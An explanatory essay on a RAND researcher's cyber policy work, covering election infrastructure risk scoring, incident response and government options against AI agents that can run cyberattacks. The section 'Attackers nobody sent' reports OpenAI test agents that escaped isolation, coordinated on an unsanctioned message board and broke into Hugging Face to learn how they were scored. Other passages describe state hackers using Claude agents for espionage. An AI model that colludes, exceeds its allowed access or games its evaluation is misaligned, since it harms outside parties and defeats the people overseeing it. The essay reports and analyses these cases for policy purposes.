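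Some cyber incidents are much more disruptive than spying. In *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents*, Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) compared responses to large cyber incidents with responses to natural disasters, terrorist attacks and public health emergencies. They found the cyber incidents harder to prepare for because there is usually little warning, the extent of the damage is uncertain, and the early signs can look just like those of an ordinary incident. Responders also have much less experience with them than with, for example, hurricanes. Many of the organizations involved are private companies that cooperate voluntarily, and some may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits or bad publicity.

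The authors recommend joint exercises between government and business, and an agreed way to decide when an incident is serious enough to activate the emergency plans. Agreement matters because a plan is of little use if each organization is waiting for another to declare an emergency. In *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents*, Kotila, Hodgson and colleagues (2022) also advise organizations to test their contingency plans, train with them and keep them up to date.

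### Ranking the risks to an election

States run American elections, and they use different equipment and divide the work with local governments in different ways. A county clerk with a small budget therefore has to decide what to protect first. In *Securing U.S. Elections*, Hodgson, Chan and colleagues (2022) developed a method for making that choice, with funding from CISA.

They divided election infrastructure into five components: voter registration databases, pollbooks that poll workers use to check people in, voting machines, tabulation (counting votes) and official websites. An attacker could try to steal information from a component, alter its data or functions, or make it unavailable. Security specialists call these attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability.

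For each type of attack on a component, the method has three ratings:

- **Likelihood** depends on how sophisticated an attacker would have to be. The researchers used fault tree analysis, which starts with a successful attack and works backward through the failures that could produce it, taking account of the security controls in place.
- **Scale** depends on whether the attack could affect a single location, a whole jurisdiction such as a county, or an entire state.
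- **Severity** depends on how much the attack would hinder officials in running the election.

The researchers then multiplied the three numbers to get a risk score, according to The Sociable's *Integrity attacks on voting machines, tabulation would have severe consequences* (2022), a news article about the report. Integrity attacks on voting machines and tabulation rated highest for severity, but integrity attacks on official websites had the highest overall score.

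The state election website rated higher than voting machines even though an attack on it would be less severe. If a hacker changed the results posted there, the ballots and the official count would be untouched, and officials could correct the page. Likelihood times scale must therefore have been higher for the website. It is always connected to the internet, so it is presumably easier to reach than a voting machine in a locked storeroom, and the scale of an attack would be large because people across the state rely on the site.

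The scale of an attack on voting machines depends heavily on when it happens. Tampering with one machine affects that machine or precinct, while tampering with the central programming could affect a whole county, or a whole state if the state prepares the machines. Attackers could also strike earlier, at a supplier. Hodgson, Brauner and Chan examined that supply chain in *Securing U.S. Elections Against Cyber Threats* (2020). They recommended a trusted supplier program with certification similar to the Defense Department's requirements for contractors, according to *Supply chain risk management key to election security*, an article from Medill National Security Zone, a Northwestern University news site.

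The method makes officials explain why they consider one attack worse than another, but the final score looks more precise than it is. If a single location counts as 1 and a state as 3, a statewide attack is scored as only three times as bad as an attack on one location, even in a state with thousands of polling places. Different numbers could produce a different ranking. The likelihood rating also measures how hard an attack is rather than how probable it is, and a capable government may have no interest in a particular county. Hodgson and colleagues leave officials to combine the ratings with what they know about possible attackers and their own systems.

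Public trust is also hard to fit into the scores. The authors warn that even a false claim of tampering with the count might reduce confidence in the result or lead to lawsuits. But severity measures how much an attack hinders officials, and a false claim may not hinder them much unless it leads to lawsuits.

### Hacking the election or influencing the voters

An attack on election infrastructure interferes with the systems used to run the vote, while an influence campaign tries to change what people believe or whether they vote. Hodgson and Jennifer Kavanagh mentioned both in *Keep Voters Healthy. Keep Elections Secure. Can the U.S. Do Both?* (2020), a RAND commentary first published in The Baltimore Sun. In a passage reproduced by Giving Compass, a website for charitable donors, they wrote that US adversaries had stepped up cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns during the pandemic,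 and they expected them to exploit the difficulties of voting under those conditions.

The two threats come closest at official websites. If a hacker changes a polling place's address on a county website, that is an integrity attack, which the risk method covers. The method doesn't cover the same wrong address posted on social media, because no election system has failed, even though the post may also send voters to the wrong place.

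## What does he say governments should do about AI that can carry out cyberattacks?

Hodgson thinks governments should decide in advance how they will choose a response to AI cyberattacks, because nobody knows exactly what AI will be able to do in them or when. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) advised policymakers to expect malicious actors to use AI in their attacks. It recommended more wargames, more AI expertise and access within government, more resilient infrastructure, and responsible use of AI in cyber defense. Within eight months, AI agents were doing much of what the paper had described as emerging, which supports its advice to prepare early but leaves governments less time to do so.

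They write about AI that can plan and execute offensive cyberspace operations, which are intended to project power against a target rather than defend one's own networks. This requires more capability than helping a human hacker. A chatbot can explain an error message or draft a convincing email, but a person still has to choose each step and carry it out. An AI agent can try something, look at the result and pick the next step itself. People may still select the target and step in occasionally, but the operation needs far fewer skilled people.

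### Seven kinds of response

Hodgson and colleagues wrote questions to help officials choose among actions in seven areas: private-sector engagement, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence. Questions suit a technology that is hard to forecast, because a detailed plan for one type of attack could be out of date before anyone used it. But officials can answer every question and still disagree about what to do.

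A real case shows how the seven areas might apply. The month RAND published the report, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for espionage against about 30 companies and government agencies. According to *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026), people chose the targets and built the system that directed the agents, and AI then did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Most of the attempted break-ins failed, but a few succeeded.

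The government would first need to work with the private sector, because Anthropic discovered the campaign and was able to disrupt it. Officials would need to know whether the company would tell them soon enough to warn the other targets. Intelligence agencies would then have to check the attribution and look for similar campaigns on systems that no American company monitors. They may struggle to recognize these campaigns because, according to Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026), the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack relied on new AI capabilities or conventional methods.

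Prosecutors could charge the hackers but probably couldn't arrest them in China. The Treasury could impose sanctions on any companies that helped them. The Commerce Department could restrict exports of advanced chips, but that wouldn't have stopped this campaign, because the hackers used an American company's model and disguised what they were doing.

As in Hodgson's espionage cases, American spying complicates both diplomacy and military action. A military operation against the hackers' computers would risk escalation and add little if Anthropic could stop them by closing their accounts. It would help to decide in advance what would change that judgment, perhaps evidence that the agents were preparing to shut down a power grid, or an attack that continued after the developer had done all it could.

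Unlike sanctions or criminal charges, closing an account doesn't require attribution, so a government can request it before the investigation ends.

### Two RAND studies, a month apart

In late 2025, it was unclear how much the Chinese campaign had proved. Maschmeyer notes that Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its product sound powerful and that security researchers criticized the company for publishing no technical details they could check. The agents relied almost entirely on known tools, and sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as secret. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a policy memo, calls the operation's impact unknown but describes the operation as apparently the first public example of AI autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets.

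Other RAND researchers then tested AI's abilities more carefully. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial they ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. The participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of security challenges that built up to a complete operation.

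Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences between the groups were generally not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. It helped novices most with the first questions, perhaps by teaching them the basics or encouraging them to continue. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse at least one request.

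These results are only weak evidence that AI made no difference. An 18-point gain among novices would matter a great deal if real, but a trial of 157 people, divided by both skill and access to AI, could easily fail to confirm it.

In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, using models that were publicly available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had been given up to eight. Solving all of them cost less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful cyber knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only occasionally, when a process got stuck.

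The two studies are compatible because the first tested people getting help from chatbots, while the second tested agents that ran on newer models and did the work themselves. Together they support Hodgson's decision to concentrate on AI that can plan and execute an operation, since a government that measured only how much a chatbot helps a person would have missed the larger change.

The second study has limits too. No novices took part, so the conclusion that they could do the same is inferred from how simple the instructions were. The target systems were vulnerable, and nobody was defending them. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that AI may also be helping defenders, and they want future tests to include people who can detect an attack and fight back.

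RAND published the trial on May 28 and the follow-up on June 25. A government that had waited for the trial before deciding whether to prepare would have seen little reason to worry, then learned four weeks later that the result described an earlier generation of AI. That same week, Regan (2026), in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, reported a warning from an international alliance of intelligence agencies that AI models able to launch major attacks were only months away. Hodgson's advice to prepare without waiting for a reliable forecast looks sensible when the forecasts change this fast.

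### Attackers nobody sent

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main goal seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

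A warning about malicious actors who use AI doesn't quite fit this case, because no hostile government or criminal group appears to have directed the agents. There was nobody abroad to sanction or negotiate with, and threats of retaliation wouldn't have helped, since they work on people who fear the consequences.

Some of the seven areas still apply, but the government has to direct its actions at the developer. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Mehta (2026) argues in *Out of Bounds*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the incident exposed deep flaws in the leading AI companies' security and in how governments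 regulate them.

Officials facing an attack by AI agents need to ask early whether anyone controls them. If a foreign government does, it can call them off, so the usual tools for influencing governments make sense. If nobody does, the priority is to find whoever runs the computers the agents are on and get them to shut the agents down.

### Does AI favor attackers or defenders?

How urgently governments need to act also depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Michael Sulmeyer, the first US assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, thinks AI will make cyberattacks much more useful to states. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) notes that cyber weapons have rarely had the broad, lasting effects that people have long predicted. He says this is because attackers couldn't predict the effects of their operations with confidence,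 had to work within complicated secrecy rules, and didn't have enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks at scale. He thinks the shortage of experts mattered most, and that AI agents will ease it.

If he is right, one reason for cyber coercion's poor record would matter less. A state with many capable agents could attack many targets at once and keep attacking after defenders had repaired the first few. But more agents wouldn't make an anonymous threat clearer, and an attacker who can't predict the damage still couldn't credibly promise to limit it.

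Sulmeyer's argument strengthens Hodgson's case for protecting infrastructure, since a long campaign against many targets would do more harm than one break-in. It also raises doubts about whether officials could work through seven policy areas for every incident. They might manage it for one, but an attacker who no longer lacks experts could start dozens.

Maschmeyer, who teaches cybersecurity policy at Georgia Tech, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that attackers depend on deception and defenders on detection, and that AI is much better at detection than deception. AI lets attackers do more, faster and with fewer resources, but he sees little evidence that it makes their operations more likely to succeed. The best hackers rely on creativity and cunning, which he thinks AI models lack, and the models' unpredictable errors create new ways for an operation to fail.

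He expects defenders to have a larger advantage at more important organizations, because these tend to have large networks that produce plenty of data for AI to analyze. He therefore expects AI to calm conflict between states, except that a government frustrated by the growing difficulty of attacks may risk a dramatic action and cause an escalation it didn't intend.

In one of his examples, a small group of activists used AI to steal more than 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. They needed over 1,000 separate prompts. A month earlier, another group had used human hackers to steal more than 15 times as much from the same government. This is good evidence that the AI-assisted breach wasn't unusually large, but weaker evidence of whether AI made the attackers more effective. A better comparison for that would be what the same small group could have done without AI.

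Sulmeyer thinks a lack of skilled people is the main thing holding back the best hackers, while Maschmeyer thinks it is the difficulty of fooling a competent defender. The RAND follow-up favors Sulmeyer's view on labor but doesn't test Maschmeyer's claim, because it didn't include a defender.

Later incidents are stronger evidence against Maschmeyer's view. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used AI to speed up spying on military intelligence targets in Ukrainian and European governments. Anthropic tied the activity to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the campaign hit more than 20 organizations. It also reported that two Chinese undergraduates had used an automated system to produce more than a dozen potential zero-days (flaws unknown to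 the software's maker) in one month.

Maschmeyer could answer that speed only makes attacks more efficient, and that he expects AI to be good at finding flaws. Evasion is a more direct test of his theory, because he thinks AI does it badly. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a study by the US Congress's audit agency, describes a June 2026 case in which an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against security products and make it harder to detect. The case shows an attacker using AI for evasion, but the agents worked in test environments, so it doesn't prove that they could fool an alert defender.

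His theory also holds only if both sides adopt AI, organizations fix the flaws they find, and AI keeps developing along its present lines. The second condition is the most doubtful, because AI can find a flaw in minutes, but getting someone to approve the repair can take weeks.

### Hodgson's recommendations a year later

Hodgson's four recommendations are broad. RAND's summary of them includes no deadlines, budgets or responsible agencies, so they would do poorly on the SMART test he had proposed for defense guidance three months earlier. The events of 2026 give a better idea of what each recommendation would require.

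Several organizations have run wargames of the kind he wanted. On July 21, members of the House homeland security and China committees played the US government in a crisis over Taiwan set in 2027. Their opponent was an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that the simulated attacks targeted the transport and logistics networks that American forces would need to deploy. In Europe, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, had senior German, Dutch and French officials play Cabinet members in a scenario where criminals had exploited a fictional government-backed AI model.

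Another exercise, part of RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, dealt with a problem much like the Hugging Face break-in. Participants acted as the president's top national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They most needed to determine who or what was behind the attack, because that would shape the international response.

AI is likely to make attribution harder. Investigators have traditionally treated sophistication as a sign that a state was behind an operation, but that sign is unreliable if two students can produce potential zero-days. In the RAND follow-up, one AI model also used progress that a different model had left behind on a target, so a single break-in could contain the work of two unrelated attackers. Exercises can show officials how they would act while still unsure who was responsible. They are less useful for predicting attacks, because the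 players face only scenarios the designers thought of.

The British government's position shows why governments need both expertise and access to AI models. Its AI Security Institute commissioned the RAND trial and has also reported on Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company released only to selected users. Officials who can't use such a model have to rely on its developer's description. Access also has to be continuous, as the change between May and June showed.

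The recommendation for resilient infrastructure holds up best, because resilience works against runaway agents as well as human attackers. Resilience doesn't always require advanced technology. GAO described a February 2026 case in which an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to carry out a widespread attack. The compromised devices had weak passwords and no second login check.

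Maschmeyer's argument helps in deciding where the money should go, because he expects small organizations that can't afford advanced defenses to suffer most, even if AI helps defenders overall. Many of the county election offices in Hodgson's earlier work would fit that description. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* proposes that a coalition of private companies, ideally brought together by the executive branch, help secure small businesses, free and open-source software and old industrial control systems.

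The US government has embraced the use of AI in cyber defense. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* quotes a pledge in the March 2026 national cyber strategy to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both defense and disruption. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) offers some support for this approach, concluding that AI could shift the balance toward defenders over the longer term if investment and coordination continue. In the meantime, attackers may adopt AI faster because they can accept more risk and have less need to worry about collateral damage.

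Hodgson advised integrating AI "responsibly," and the Hugging Face break-in shows more concretely what that means. An agent that hunts for intruders needs broad access to the network it protects. Before granting that access, an agency should know which systems the agent can reach, who is monitoring it, and how to shut it off.
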